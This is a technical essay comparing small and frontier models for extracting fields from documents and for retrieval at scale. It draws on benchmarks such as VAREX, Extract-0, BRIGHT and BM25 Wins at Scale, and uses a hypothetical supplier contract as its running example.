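A schema-filling model gets a document and a template that lists the fields and their types. NuMind's *NuExtract3 W8A8* page describes one with 4 billion parameters that reads text or page images. For the Harlow contract, a template and its result could look like this:

| Field | Type | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | exact text | Harlow Packaging |
| Notice period in days | whole number | 90 |
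| Form of notice | writing, email or other | writing |
| Renewal date | date | null |

The null means the model found no renewal date. The output is JSON, a format that other software can read. Because the model writes this output token by token, it can convert "ninety" to 90 but can also miscopy a figure.

Small general models often fail at the format. Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026), in *VAREX*, tested 20 models on 1,777 one-page US government forms, which software had filled with invented names, dates and amounts. A field counted as right only if it matched exactly. These are the results from page images:

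| Model | Parameters | Fields right | Fields right, forms with tables | Forms with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 98.0% | 97.7% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 96.6% | 95.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 94.8% | 93.5% | 64.3% |
| NuExtract 2.0 | 2 billion | 90.8% | 87.3% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 34.2% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, the base of NuExtract 2.0 | 2 billion | 9.7% | 8.9% | 4.3% |

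The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL often wrapped its values in parts of the template, and some other small models returned the template itself. On forms where Qwen3-VL's output had the right format, it got 91.5% of the fields right. The formatting errors came mostly from templates that define a group of fields once and refer back to it. When Barzelay and colleagues wrote those definitions out in full, which requires no training, the model's score on the affected forms rose from 27.4% to 91.8%.

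*ExStrucTiny* (2026) found that only models with at least 12 billion parameters produced enough valid output, except for NuExtract 2.0, which was trained for extraction and managed it with 2 billion. Extraction training can apparently make up for some of the difference in size here, but not all of it, since NuExtract 2.0 still made errors on almost half of the forms and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about a sixth.

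NuMind reports a better result for its own model in its *NuExtract 2.0* announcement, where the PRO version scores more than 9 F-score points above GPT-4.1. This doesn't contradict IBM's result, because NuMind used a different version of the model and a different test. But IBM, unlike NuMind, had no product to promote in its comparison with GPT-4o.

NuMind compared the newer NuExtract3 only with small open models, on about 600 documents. NuExtract3 scored 0.651 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.479. Qwen failed to finish 170 of the documents, often because its reasoning fell into a loop, while NuExtract3 failed on only 27. If failures were scored as zero, both models averaged 0.67 to 0.68 on the documents they finished. Qwen probably failed on the harder documents, so NuExtract3 may still be the better extractor, but much of its lead comes from finishing more documents.

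### Poor scans

The forms in VAREX are cleaner than the pages in many archives. Barzelay and colleagues repeated the test at 50 dots per inch, a quarter of the original resolution. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 98.0% to 96.3%, while GPT-4o's fell to 65.7% and that of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to 56.9%. The 2-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 lost less than 5 points and scored 80.9%. Size is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles blurred pages.

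Old scans are difficult for NuExtract3 too. Hugging Face user davanstrien reports a score of 37.8 out of 100 for transcribing them in *Add olmOCR-bench old_scans result (community)*. The test checks whether certain text appears in the transcript and in the right order. Later steps can't correct a wrong number in the transcript without going back to the image.

A model can sometimes read a table from text alone, without an image. The simplest way of extracting text from a PDF can separate numbers from their columns. On VAREX, using spaces to keep the columns aligned raised the 2-billion-parameter InternVL3.5's score from 75.8% to 88.9%, higher than the 85.6% it scored with images.

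### What Extract-0's score measures

In *Extract-0*, Godoy (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 280,128 synthetic extraction examples for $196. The model's mean reward on 1,000 test tasks was 0.573, compared with 0.464 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.457 for GPT-4.1.

The reward is the average similarity between the model's fields and the expected ones, or zero if the output isn't valid JSON or lacks a required field. A small embedding model measures similarity for text. For numbers, similarity falls as the relative error grows, and for dates it halves with each year of error.

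Suppose a model names Harlow Packaging correctly, gives a notice period of 60 days instead of 90, and gets the contract's end date wrong by a year. The three fields score about 1, 0.67 and 0.5, for a mean of 0.72, which is well above Extract-0's average even though two of the three facts are wrong. Godoy notes a similar problem with names: "John Smith" scores high when the document has "John P. Smith".

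The test also favours the trained model. The same generator produced the test tasks and the training examples by recombining fields and passages from the same documents. Godoy set aside individual examples rather than whole documents, so Extract-0 may have trained on some of the test passages. Some expected outputs also follow conventions that a model couldn't infer from the template. In one example in the paper, the template defines a method's name as a single piece of text, but the expected output is a list of three names. A general model that follows the template would lose points there, while Extract-0 could learn the convention in training.

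The result is better evidence of what cheap training does for a small model. Training raised the base model's score from 0.232 to 0.573 and the share of its outputs that were valid JSON from 42.7% to 89.0%.

### Contracts

The test closest to the Harlow case is in *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which compared Olava Extract, a model trained on contracts, with a newer set of five general models. Each model read 24 public contracts in full and filled in 26 fields, including notice periods. At least two lawyers had labelled each contract.

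| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract, in a batch | 0.812 | 0.874 | 0.842 | $0.018 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.783 | 0.860 | 0.820 | $0.187 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.777 | 0.862 | 0.817 | $0.258 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.686 | 0.902 | 0.779 | $0.262 |

On the notice needed to terminate, Olava Extract had an F1 of 0.750, between Opus 4.6 at 0.710 and GPT-5.4 at 0.765. All the models did badly on amounts of money. Opus 4.6 had the best F1 for a contract's annual value, at 0.476, and Olava Extract had 0.333. Finding the annual value can require arithmetic. For example, a contract may state a fee of $10,000 a month but not the annual total of $120,000.

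Lincoln and colleagues work for Onit, which makes Olava Extract, and they don't give its parameter count. A two-point lead on 24 contracts could easily be chance. Olava Extract had also been trained on 89,517 labels in the required output format, while the general models were given no examples. The scoring software didn't convert dates or amounts to a common form, which probably helped Olava Extract because it had been trained on the expected style. Olava Extract therefore appears to have matched the frontier models of early 2026 on this task.

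Olava Extract's cost advantage depends on volume. It ran on two rented H200 GPUs, and processing contracts one at a time raised the cost to $0.147 per contract, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cheapest general models may now cost less than even its batch price. At Claude Haiku 5.5's rates, reading a 50,000-token contract and writing 5,000 tokens costs about $0.0075.

### Documents with their own rules

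Cheap general models do much worse on difficult documents. In *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 100 synthetic documents, averaging 26 pages, with complicated rules, diagrams and charts. They tested general models and commercial extraction services on the same documents and templates. The general models ran as coding agents, which can write programs to search the file and check their arithmetic.

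| System | Documents with no errors | Average F1 | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 0.931 | $0.412 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 0.963 | $0.952 |
| LlamaExtract, highest tier | 56% | 0.927 | $0.366 |
| Datalab Accurate | 42% | 0.825 | $0.073 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic | 38% | 0.806 | $0.031 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12% | 0.602 | $0.047 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0.531 | $0.011 |

Haiku 5.5 costs more per page than LlamaExtract Agentic and makes far more errors. Services like LlamaExtract may run large models internally, so their results support specialised software but not necessarily small models. Zhang and colleagues work for the company behind LlamaExtract.

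These documents are harder than those in an ordinary archive. Zhang and colleagues aimed for tasks that few or none of their trial systems could complete perfectly, then included some of those systems in the final test. They also allowed three hours per document. With a 30-minute limit, Opus 5.5 would have completed only 51% without errors.

In one of the documents, a model can copy a number correctly and still give the wrong answer. The document contains an investment report followed by several amendments. Under a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces the earlier tables in full. One holding is worth 181,170 in the original table and 164,865 in the last restatement, 27 pages later. A model that misses the rule copies this and many other outdated figures, getting 308 of 3,986 fields wrong. A supplier contract with amendments has the same structure.

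### Answering from several pages

A larger model generally helps more with composing an answer than with picking out items. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, found that large models did better at question answering. In topic extraction, a 9-billion-parameter model came first, although the top seven models' scores were too close to tell apart. Small models still need to be chosen carefully, because those with up to 20 billion parameters averaged 0.494 on topic extraction, compared with 0.610 for the large ones.

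Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, varied both the size of the reader and the number of pages it received. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model from 2025, and three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on two sets of questions about long PDFs. The same page-image retriever chose the pages for every reader. The figures are percentages of the maximum score:

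| Test and reader | 2 pages | 5 pages | 10 pages | 20 pages | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc, Qwen3.5-4B | 48.4 | 51.2 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 52.6 |
| MMLongBench-Doc, Qwen3.5-9B | 50.0 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 55.9 |
| MMLongBench-Doc, Qwen3.5-27B | 52.3 | 56.5 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 58.8 |
| MMLongBench-Doc, Sonnet 4.5 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 47.7 |
| LongDocURL, Qwen3.5-4B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 59.8 | 60.6 | 56.9 |
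| LongDocURL, Qwen3.5-9B | 58.5 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 59.2 |
| LongDocURL, Qwen3.5-27B | 58.9 | 61.5 | 62.3 | 62.3 | – |
| LongDocURL, Sonnet 4.5 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 62.8 | 36.0 |

Every reader's accuracy rises as it receives more pages, up to about ten. After that, the Qwen models stay level and Sonnet drops slightly, though gaps below about 3 points on the first test and 2 on the second are within the margin of error. Twenty pages use roughly twice as many tokens as ten, so there is little reason to send twenty. Sonnet's accuracy falls sharply on whole LongDocURL documents, mostly because its API accepts at most 100 images per request. Ak and colleagues therefore had to merge the pages of longer documents into fewer, less legible images.

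With ten pages as input, going from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen to the 27-billion one adds 6.6 points on MMLongBench-Doc and 2.5 on LongDocURL. Sonnet scores slightly below the smallest Qwen on MMLongBench-Doc but above all three Qwen models on LongDocURL. So, at least in 2025, a frontier model did not always beat a small one at simply reading page images.

Better retrieval would fix only some of the errors. The first five retrieved pages included at least one with evidence for 84% of the answerable questions on MMLongBench-Doc and 90% on LongDocURL. But the models given five pages scored only 50% to 57% on MMLongBench-Doc and 59% to 64% on LongDocURL. Although some questions need several pages, many of the remaining errors must come from how the models read the pages. Letting the models reason before answering raised their MMLongBench-Doc scores by 2 to 6 points.

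The larger models gained most when they could choose what to read. Ak and colleagues ran the readers as agents that could search the text, open pages and enlarge tables. On MMLongBench-Doc, Sonnet reached 62.5% this way and Qwen3.5-27B reached 61.6%. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 49.7% and the smallest 47.1%, both lower than with ten fixed pages. The smallest model often kept going after submitting its answer, and used 77,000 input tokens per question, compared with Sonnet's 20,000.

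### More documents instead of a larger reader

A larger collection can sometimes make up for a smaller reader. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, split 264 million web pages into 12 equal parts and gave Qwen3 readers of five sizes access to between one and 12 of them. The reader always received eight short passages. This table shows how many parts the smaller model needed to match the next larger one with a single part, on three sets of general-knowledge questions:

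| Smaller and larger reader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| 1.7 and 4 billion | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 and 8 billion | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 and 14 billion | 2 | 2 | 1 |

For readers with at least 4 billion parameters, doubling the collection is usually enough to catch up with the next larger reader. A larger collection makes the eight passages more likely to contain the answer, but hardly changes the readers' ability to use an answer that is there. The smallest readers need more parts of the collection mainly because they start further behind. With a single part, the 0.6-billion-parameter reader is 8.1 F1 points behind the next larger one on Natural Questions, while the 8-billion-parameter reader is only 1.8 points behind the next one up.

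The larger reader can also search the larger collection. With all 12 parts of the collection, the 14-billion-parameter model still beat the 4-billion-parameter one on Natural Questions, with an F1 score of 50.4 against 47.9, although its lead had shrunk from 4.0 points to 2.5. Most of the benefit of extra pages came from the first four or five parts.

The method suits facts that many web pages repeat, but Harlow's notice period is in only one contract. Adding 200,000 more documents to the archive would only add termination clauses that could be mistaken for Harlow's.

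Science questions show a similar limit. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) concludes that good retrieval partly compensates for a smaller model, but that complex reasoning still requires model capacity. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), retrieval raised the score of Google's Gemma 4 from 34.7 to 48.5 on 250 questions about nuclear fusion, still below the best four models. Retrieval barely helped GPT-5.4, presumably because it had already learned more of the material.

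### When the document has no answer

The reader should return null when the retrieved passage doesn't contain the answer. This can happen because the retriever missed the contract, or because clause 14 only refers to the framework agreement. A plausible but unsupported "30 days" does more harm than a null, because the software could respond to a null by searching again.

Both kinds of small extractor can abstain. A span marker returns nothing if no span passes the threshold, and a schema filler writes null. In one of NuMind's examples, the input mentions apples and coffee bought for $12.40 in total, and NuExtract3 fills in the total but leaves the price of each item empty. A general model can also leave missing values empty if the prompt includes that instruction.

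Precision gives some idea of how often models answer when they shouldn't. In the contract test, GPT-5.4 gave 46 wrong answers for every 100 right ones, Opus 4.6 gave 29 and Olava Extract 23. But these counts include wrong values for fields that did have an answer. Lincoln and colleagues also chose contracts in which a first pass had found at least 22 of the 26 fields, so few fields were empty. A team can measure this better by adding questions with no answer to its own test and counting false answers separately from missed ones, because otherwise a model that always guesses can look better than a cautious one.

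### Checking the answer with a small model

The cheapest way to check a quoted number doesn't use a model. Software can require the model reading the passage to quote its source sentence, then search for that sentence in the passage and for the number in the sentence. This catches invented quotations and miscopied digits, but not a correctly copied number that doesn't answer the question.

A small fact-checking model can often check whether a passage supports an answer. It takes the passage and a claim, such as "Harlow Packaging must receive 90 days' notice", and returns the probability that the passage supports the claim. Some versions also separate claims that the passage contradicts from claims it doesn't mention, which gives the same three categories as ContractNLI, a dataset of contract questions that Lincoln and colleagues describe. Checking an answer is a much narrower job than writing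 one, and a decision model can do it as a yes/no question. At Perplexity Decider's price of $0.02 per million tokens, checking 1,000 answers against passages of 500 tokens costs one cent.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the checker flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It flags 125 answers, which a larger model or a person can review. Of the 875 that pass, 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%. The real rates depend on the documents, and a team has to measure them before relying on the checker.

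A checker helps most when a reader has written several sentences from several passages, because it can test each sentence against the passage cited for it. It doesn't help if the passage is out of date. Given only the original table of the investment report, even a perfect checker would approve the figure of 181,170. To reject it, the checker would also need the restated table and the note on page 2, which the retriever or search agent has to find.

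## What changes with unfamiliar subjects, harder questions and larger collections?

Frontier models help most when recognising the right document takes reasoning, or when nobody has trained a small model on the subject. They help less as the collection grows, because the system then depends more on software that can rank every document with little compute, whichever model reads the results.

### Business documents and reasoning questions

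*Beyond Semantic Similarity*, by researchers at Nvidia, tested one search agent on two very different benchmarks. ViDoRe v3 consists of professional documents. In BRIGHT, a question and the right document may share an idea but few words. The agent starts from the embedding model's first results. If a run fails, for example because the input is full, the software merges the rankings from all searches so far.

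The scores are nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100. For ViDoRe v3, the "matched" embedding model is an 8-billion-parameter model for page images. For BRIGHT, it is a 3-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning questions.

| Language model running the agent | Embedding model | ViDoRe v3 | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain search | general, 1 billion | 55.8 | 19.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | general, 1 billion | 62.4 | 33.9 |
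| None, plain search | matched | 64.4 | 38.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | matched | 66.4 | 41.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | matched | 69.2 | 50.8 |

Opus 4.5 scored 4.9 points higher than its embedding model alone on the business documents and 12.5 points higher on the reasoning questions. Its lead over the open model gpt-oss-120b also grew, from 2.8 points on the business documents to 9.5 on the harder reasoning questions. One reason may be that Opus searches more often. It ran nearly four times as many searches as gpt-oss-120b on ViDoRe v3.

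An agent can partly make up for a weak embedding model. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, the gap between the two embedding models shrank by 57% on average. But on both benchmarks, plain search with the matched embedding model still beat the gpt-oss agent with the general one. A team with disappointing search results should therefore try a better embedding model before it adds an agent, which is much slower. A plain search takes 0.67 seconds, while the agents averaged 107 seconds on ViDoRe v3 (136 with Opus and 79 with gpt-oss-120b). An Opus query also probably cost more than a dollar, even with caching. A gain of 4.9 points is hardly worth a two-minute wait when someone is looking up a simple fact such as a notice period.

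### A specialist away from home

The agent on Opus 4.5 was second on the BRIGHT leaderboard in March 2026. INF-X-Retriever, a much smaller system from the AI company INF, was first with a score of 63.4. It uses a query rewriter and an embedding model, each with 7 billion parameters, and no reranker. The rewriter, which INF built on Qwen2.5 and trained by reinforcement learning, reduces a long question to a search query of under 200 words. The embedding model then runs a single search.

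This suits BRIGHT, where many queries are rambling forum posts. In INF's example, someone quotes an article on why insects fly towards lamps, disputes its reasoning and speculates about evolution, and the rewriter has to find the actual question. INF doesn't let the rewriter make up an answer to use as the search query, because a model that knows little about the subject could invent one that retrieves the wrong documents.

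Most of the score seems to come from the rewriter. In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, the embedding model alone scored 26.3 on BRIGHT, 37 points less than the full system. On the benchmark's long documents, INF reports 30.5 without the rewriter and 54.6 with it. GPT-4's rewrites added only about 6 points on average to the retrievers that Abdallah and colleagues tested. The 37-point gain is about six times as large, which suggests that INF's training fitted the rewriter closely to BRIGHT's kind of query. The system's biggest lead is on competition maths, where it scored 51.9, compared with 17.2 for the pipeline built on Diver.

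On ViDoRe v3, INF-X-Retriever scored 51.0, which is 18 points below Nvidia's agent and 13 below plain search with Nvidia's embedding model. Much of the gap arose because INF built its embedding model for text, while Nvidia built its own for page images. When the Nvidia researchers put their embedding model into INF's system, the score rose to 62.3. The same model scored 2 points higher with the original questions, so rewriting the questions did some harm. A short question such as "What is the notice period in our contract with Harlow Packaging?" contains nothing unnecessary, so a rewriter can only leave it unchanged or lose a detail.

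Nvidia's agent adapted much better. It used the same loop and tools on both benchmarks but a different embedding model for each, so the researchers' claim that it worked on both without changes is only partly true. Part of the agent's flexibility comes from switching to a specialized embedding model for each kind of document, which is at least easier than retraining a query rewriter.

Rerankers also do worse on unfamiliar material. On Su and colleagues' leaderboard, BM25 scores 14.5 on BRIGHT. Reordering its top 100 results with a MiniLM reranker lowers the score to 8.3, while using GPT-4 instead raises it to 17.0. Newer rerankers do better from a similar starting point. The best system in Gruber's test scores 26.3, still far below the agent on Opus 4.5.

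### One table and a strong model

Arye (2026), in *RAG Complexity Is a Bet Against the Model*, argues that specialized components lose their value as general models improve. A team adds a planner because its model can't break up a complicated question, or a reranker because the initial search orders results poorly. The next model may work well without these components, but the team still has to maintain them.

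Arye's own system is deliberately simple. One database table stores each passage and its vector, with one index for BM25 and another for the vectors. Claude has a single tool that can search by keyword, meaning or exact pattern, and it decides what to look for and when to stop. The embedding model is OpenAI's cheapest, and nothing in the system was trained for the task. With Claude Opus on most subjects and two small additions, the system scored 55.6 on BRIGHT in September 2026, placing second or third on the public leaderboard.

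A second test used MuSiQue, whose questions each require combining two to four facts from Wikipedia. With the cheaper Claude Haiku, the system's answers exactly matched the reference answers on 41.8% of 500 questions, compared with 33% for PAR-RAG, the best published pipeline in Arye's comparison. PAR-RAG used a different language model, Qwen-Plus, so the higher score could come from the simpler design, a stronger model or both.

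Arye's attempts to improve the system are better evidence. Five changes in a row made it worse. Forcing every search to combine keywords and vectors lowered F1 by 0.127, adding search tips to the tool's description lowered it by 0.142, and returning 20 results instead of 10 lowered it by 0.092. Asking Claude to split each question into parts lowered it by only 0.019, so the model apparently did that well enough already. But none of the five changes added a trained retriever or reranker, the components a buyer would most want to know about.

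This system's accuracy fell as questions linked more facts, from 63.6% with two to 55.8% with three and 39.6% with four. Recall was about the same for two facts and three, at 83.5% and 84.8%, so the first drop in accuracy came from how Claude used the passages. With four facts, recall also fell, to 70.3%.

INF-X-Retriever, from 2025, is a counterexample. Both of its models are small, yet nine months later it was still 7.8 points ahead of Arye's system with a frontier model. It is also far cheaper to run. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, turning a 500-token question into 200 words would cost about $0.0002, and the only remaining step is a single vector search. Opus has to process the results of every search it makes, and do so again at each later step.

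The ViDoRe v3 result supports Arye, though, because a company whose search relied on INF's rewriter would have had worse results on business documents than with no rewriter. A trained component seems worth keeping where there are many similar queries and a test set to detect when it stops helping. Arye's approach makes more sense for a few varied queries. Arye's employer, Tiger Data, sells the database used in both tests, and in the post Arye presents one of its features, copying a database within seconds or minutes, as a precondition for this way of testing changes.

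Wild, Takahashi and Uraki (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *RAG Deserves an Index*. They object that a language model that interprets raw text for every question repeats work that software could do once, when a document arrives. Their system breaks documents into short factual claims and checks each claim against its source. On 500 transcripts of broadcast interviews, this gave 85.2% correct answers from about 2,200 tokens per question, while ordinary passages gave at best 72.5% from 16,300 tokens. The only alternative that did about as well was the kind of complex pipeline Arye advises against, which adds context to each passage, combines two kinds of search and then reranks the results.

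### From a thousand documents to half a million

Most benchmarks test a system at one collection size. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varies the size and keeps everything else fixed. It uses 500 questions and a fictional company's synthetic emails, chat threads, tickets and meeting transcripts. The smallest of its 28 collections has 1,144 documents, including every document that answers a question and more than 400 decoys, many of which are about the right subject but give the wrong version, date or decision. Each larger collection adds about 25% more background documents, up to 511,959, so any drop in a system's score must come from the extra background.

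BM25 and an embedding search each passed five passages to Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, which answered from them. The same model also ran as a file agent without an index. It worked much like a coding agent, listing folders, searching for exact strings and opening files. The score, from 0 to 100, combines correctness and completeness.

| Documents | Tokens | BM25 | File agent | Embedding search |
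|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 1.7 million | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 |
| 6,980 | 8.5 million | 70.1 | 69.9 | 51.0 |
| 21,614 | 25.6 million | 64.9 | 62.6 | 44.2 |
| 131,876 | 154.7 million | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 |
| 511,959 | 600.8 million | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 |

The agent started with a small lead that could be chance, and it used 226,000 tokens per question, 39 times as many as BM25. BM25 overtook it when the collection reached around 10 million tokens and finished almost 20 points ahead. By 21,614 documents, the agent was already using 60 times as many tokens because it had to look in more places.

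Much of this comes from the agent's tools. Suppose the agent searches the Harlow archive for the exact words "notice period". Among 1,000 documents, perhaps a dozen contain them, and the agent can open every one. Among half a million, thousands do, but the tool returns at most 30 file paths and doesn't rank them. The agent then has to keep guessing narrower phrases and searching again. BM25 scores the whole collection in one step, and because "Harlow" is a rare word, it ranks the right contract above thousands of others that mention notice periods.

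Wang and colleagues confirmed this by giving the same agent a BM25 search tool. These are the results for 150 of the questions on the full collection:

| System | Score | Questions with at least one relevant document found | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| File agent | 36.9 | 39.0% | 895,000 |
| BM25, one search | 54.8 | 71.6% | 5,800 |
| Agent with BM25 | 69.4 | 78.0% | 101,000 |

On the questions where the file agent found a relevant document, it averaged 85.9, while BM25 averaged 73.8 on the questions where it found one. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they are consistent with the agent failing at finding documents rather than reading them. The agent also used up its 80 model calls on 31% of questions with the full collection. Its accuracy fell on the other questions too, so a larger allowance would have helped only partly.

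Better file tools might postpone the crossover. The agent could read only the first 8,000 characters of a file, about three pages. That rarely mattered for documents averaging 1,200 tokens, but the agent would never have reached clause 14 on page nine of the Harlow contract. The wording of the questions matters too. When Wang and colleagues rephrased about 150 questions, the agent led BM25 by 9 points on 1,144 documents and by 7 on 2,254. They didn't repeat the test on larger collections, where the results would have been most interesting.

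Although BM25 led overall, the file agent did better on some kinds of question. With 42,587 documents, the agent scored 56 on questions that ask for a complete list, and BM25 scored 27. The agent was also ahead when documents contradicted each other. BM25 did better when the collection contained no answer, because a reader given five unhelpful passages usually declined to answer, while the agent sometimes kept looking until it settled on an unsupported answer.

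### When keywords lose

The poor result for embedding search probably reflects this test more than embedding models in general. The company's questions contain exact names and terms, which suits BM25, and the decoys resemble the right documents in meaning. The embedding model was also small (0.6 billion parameters).

The order is reversed on 2.68 million Wikipedia paragraphs. *Retriever-Free Retrieval* (Wan, Jünger and colleagues, 2026) tested retrievers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries from people who hadn't seen the text with the answer. BM25's recall@10 was 42.3%, compared with 87.2% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 Embedding. So a large collection does need an index that can rank everything, but whether to rank by keywords or vectors depends on how people phrase their questions. Internal company searches often name a supplier, a project or a ticket number, so BM25 has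 a better chance there than on the open web.

Indexes that need a language model to build them did badly in Wang and colleagues' test. Graph methods have a model read every passage and extract the people, things and relations in it. The best of them, HippoRAG 2, scored 41.0 on 131,876 documents, 14 points below BM25, after using 724 million tokens to build its index. Another, LightRAG, repeatedly rewrites its entries as it merges them, so the number of tokens it uses grows faster than the collection. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would need about 102 billion tokens to index the full collection. Even at GPT-6 Luna's input price, that would cost more than $10,000.

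### Is keyword search enough for an agent?

*Rethinking Agentic Search with Piika* (Hsu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Piika, a search agent from the University of Waterloo and Stencilzeit, on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, whose collection is similar in size to the largest one in *BM25 Wins at Scale*. An earlier agent using GPT-5 and BM25 had answered 58.3% of the questions correctly for $400. Piika, also using GPT-5 and BM25, answered 74.6% correctly for $95, or 11 cents per question. That was slightly more than the 73.0% scored by an agent that combined GPT-5 with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 Embedding, which had cost $361.

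Two changes account for much of the improvement. One is how many results the agent can reach. Each search retrieves up to 1,000 documents but shows only five excerpts, so most of the results never take up space in the model's input. The agent can page through the rest or open a document without searching again.

The other change is to BM25's two constants. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, set k₁ to 25 and b to 1. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word then count 7.4 times as much as one, compared with 1.74 times at the more usual k₁ of 0.9. With b at 1, a document twice as long needs twice as many occurrences to get the same score. These values suit BrowseComp-Plus, where documents average over 5,000 words and a single mention of a name is weak evidence of what a document is about. They raised accuracy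 by 18% over the default settings, at no extra cost per search. An archive of short passages would need different values.

The earlier version also shows how much depends on the model doing the searching. "Retrieved" is the share of relevant documents that appear anywhere in the search results, and "excerpt seen" is the share for which the agent looked at an excerpt.

| Model, with BM25 | Correct answers | Retrieved | Excerpt seen | Cost per question |
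|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.8% | 94.1% | 58.2% | $0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.1% | 94.5% | 67.9% | $0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.8% | 81.2% | 43.3% | $0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 90.5% | 62.7% | $0.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 94.7% | 73.6% | $0.35 |

Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 retrieved nearly the same share of the relevant documents, but GPT-5.5's share of correct answers was 28 percentage points higher. When each search returns 1,000 results, a relevant document can easily appear somewhere in the list. Choosing which results to read and working out the answer is harder, and the stronger model did better at this. Price was a poor guide to performance, since DeepSeek V4 Flash came within two points of Opus 4.7 for about a tenth of the cost.

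Piika's result shows that keyword search can be enough for these questions, but not that it is better than embedding search. Hsu and colleagues paired all their own agents with BM25. An embedding model with the same tools and the same 1,000 results might have scored higher.

### Choosing branches of a tree

DecisionRAG, the system in *Retriever-Free Retrieval*, searches a hierarchy as the file agent does, but it evaluates all the branches of a level at once instead of opening them one by one. It needs no first-stage search and no training for the task. The decision model Jev evaluates the branches, so the system generates no text while it searches.

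Wikipedia had no suitable hierarchy, so Wan and colleagues grouped 108,626 pages into 1,000 clusters and had a small language model describe each one in a sentence. For every question, Jev estimates which clusters are worth exploring and keeps 150. It then judges the roughly 17,500 pages in those clusters by their titles, keeps 30 and scores their paragraphs. Finally, it uses a multiple-choice question to rank the best five paragraphs. In the Harlow archive, the levels could be suppliers, then documents, then clauses.

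On Natural Questions, the paragraph DecisionRAG ranked first was right for 65.4% of questions, compared with 60.8% when GPT-5 reranked the results of an embedding search. DecisionRAG led bge-reranker-v2-m3 by 10.6 points and the much larger 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 Reranker by 17.4, the lead that Wan and colleagues emphasise. When Jev simply reranked the top 100 results of an embedding search, without the tree, it did about as well as the full system with added embedding results on two of the four benchmarks and clearly worse on the other two. BRIGHT was not one of the four, so DecisionRAG can't be compared with INF-X-Retriever.

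A decision model suits this job much better than a frontier model that writes out its choices. When GPT-5 chose branches of the same tree, a question took 251 seconds and cost 57 cents, compared with 1.7 seconds and 2.3 cents for Jev. GPT-5 was 4 points more accurate on questions about UK government guidance and 6 points less accurate on 100 questions from Natural Questions.

In theory, the search time grows very slowly with the collection. If every branch splits into b smaller ones and a decision takes 0.2 seconds, a collection of N passages takes about

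T = 0.2 × log_b(N) seconds, with the logarithm rounded up.

With b = 100, that gives 0.8 seconds for the 2.68 million Wikipedia paragraphs and one second for a billion. The measured time for Wikipedia was about twice the theoretical one, but the predicted pattern of slow growth seems right. Cost rises faster than time, from 0.2 cents per question on 4,110 passages to 2.3 cents on Wikipedia, which is not far below Neon's estimate of 3 cents for a multi-step search with GPT-5.6 Sol.

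DecisionRAG's main weakness is that it never returns to a branch it has dropped. If someone had filed Harlow's framework agreement under the name of its parent company, DecisionRAG could drop that branch at the first step. Recall@10 was 63.7% when it kept only 1% of the Wikipedia clusters and 86.2% when it kept 15%, which was as good as judging every page title, for a fifth of the cost. Adding the top results of an ordinary embedding search to the final candidates recovers some of these losses. On the UK guidance, this raised recall@10 from 71.9% to 76.3%.

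### Putting whole documents into the prompt

If a collection is small enough, the simplest option is to skip search and give the model all the text. AkitaOnRails' *Is RAG Dead?* (2026) asks why use a vector database for text that fits into a model's input, now that several models accept a million tokens. hamel.dev's *Beyond Naive RAG* answers that even 10 million tokens would be too little for many companies' documents. The Harlow archive has 400 million tokens, so it would not fit in an input of either size.

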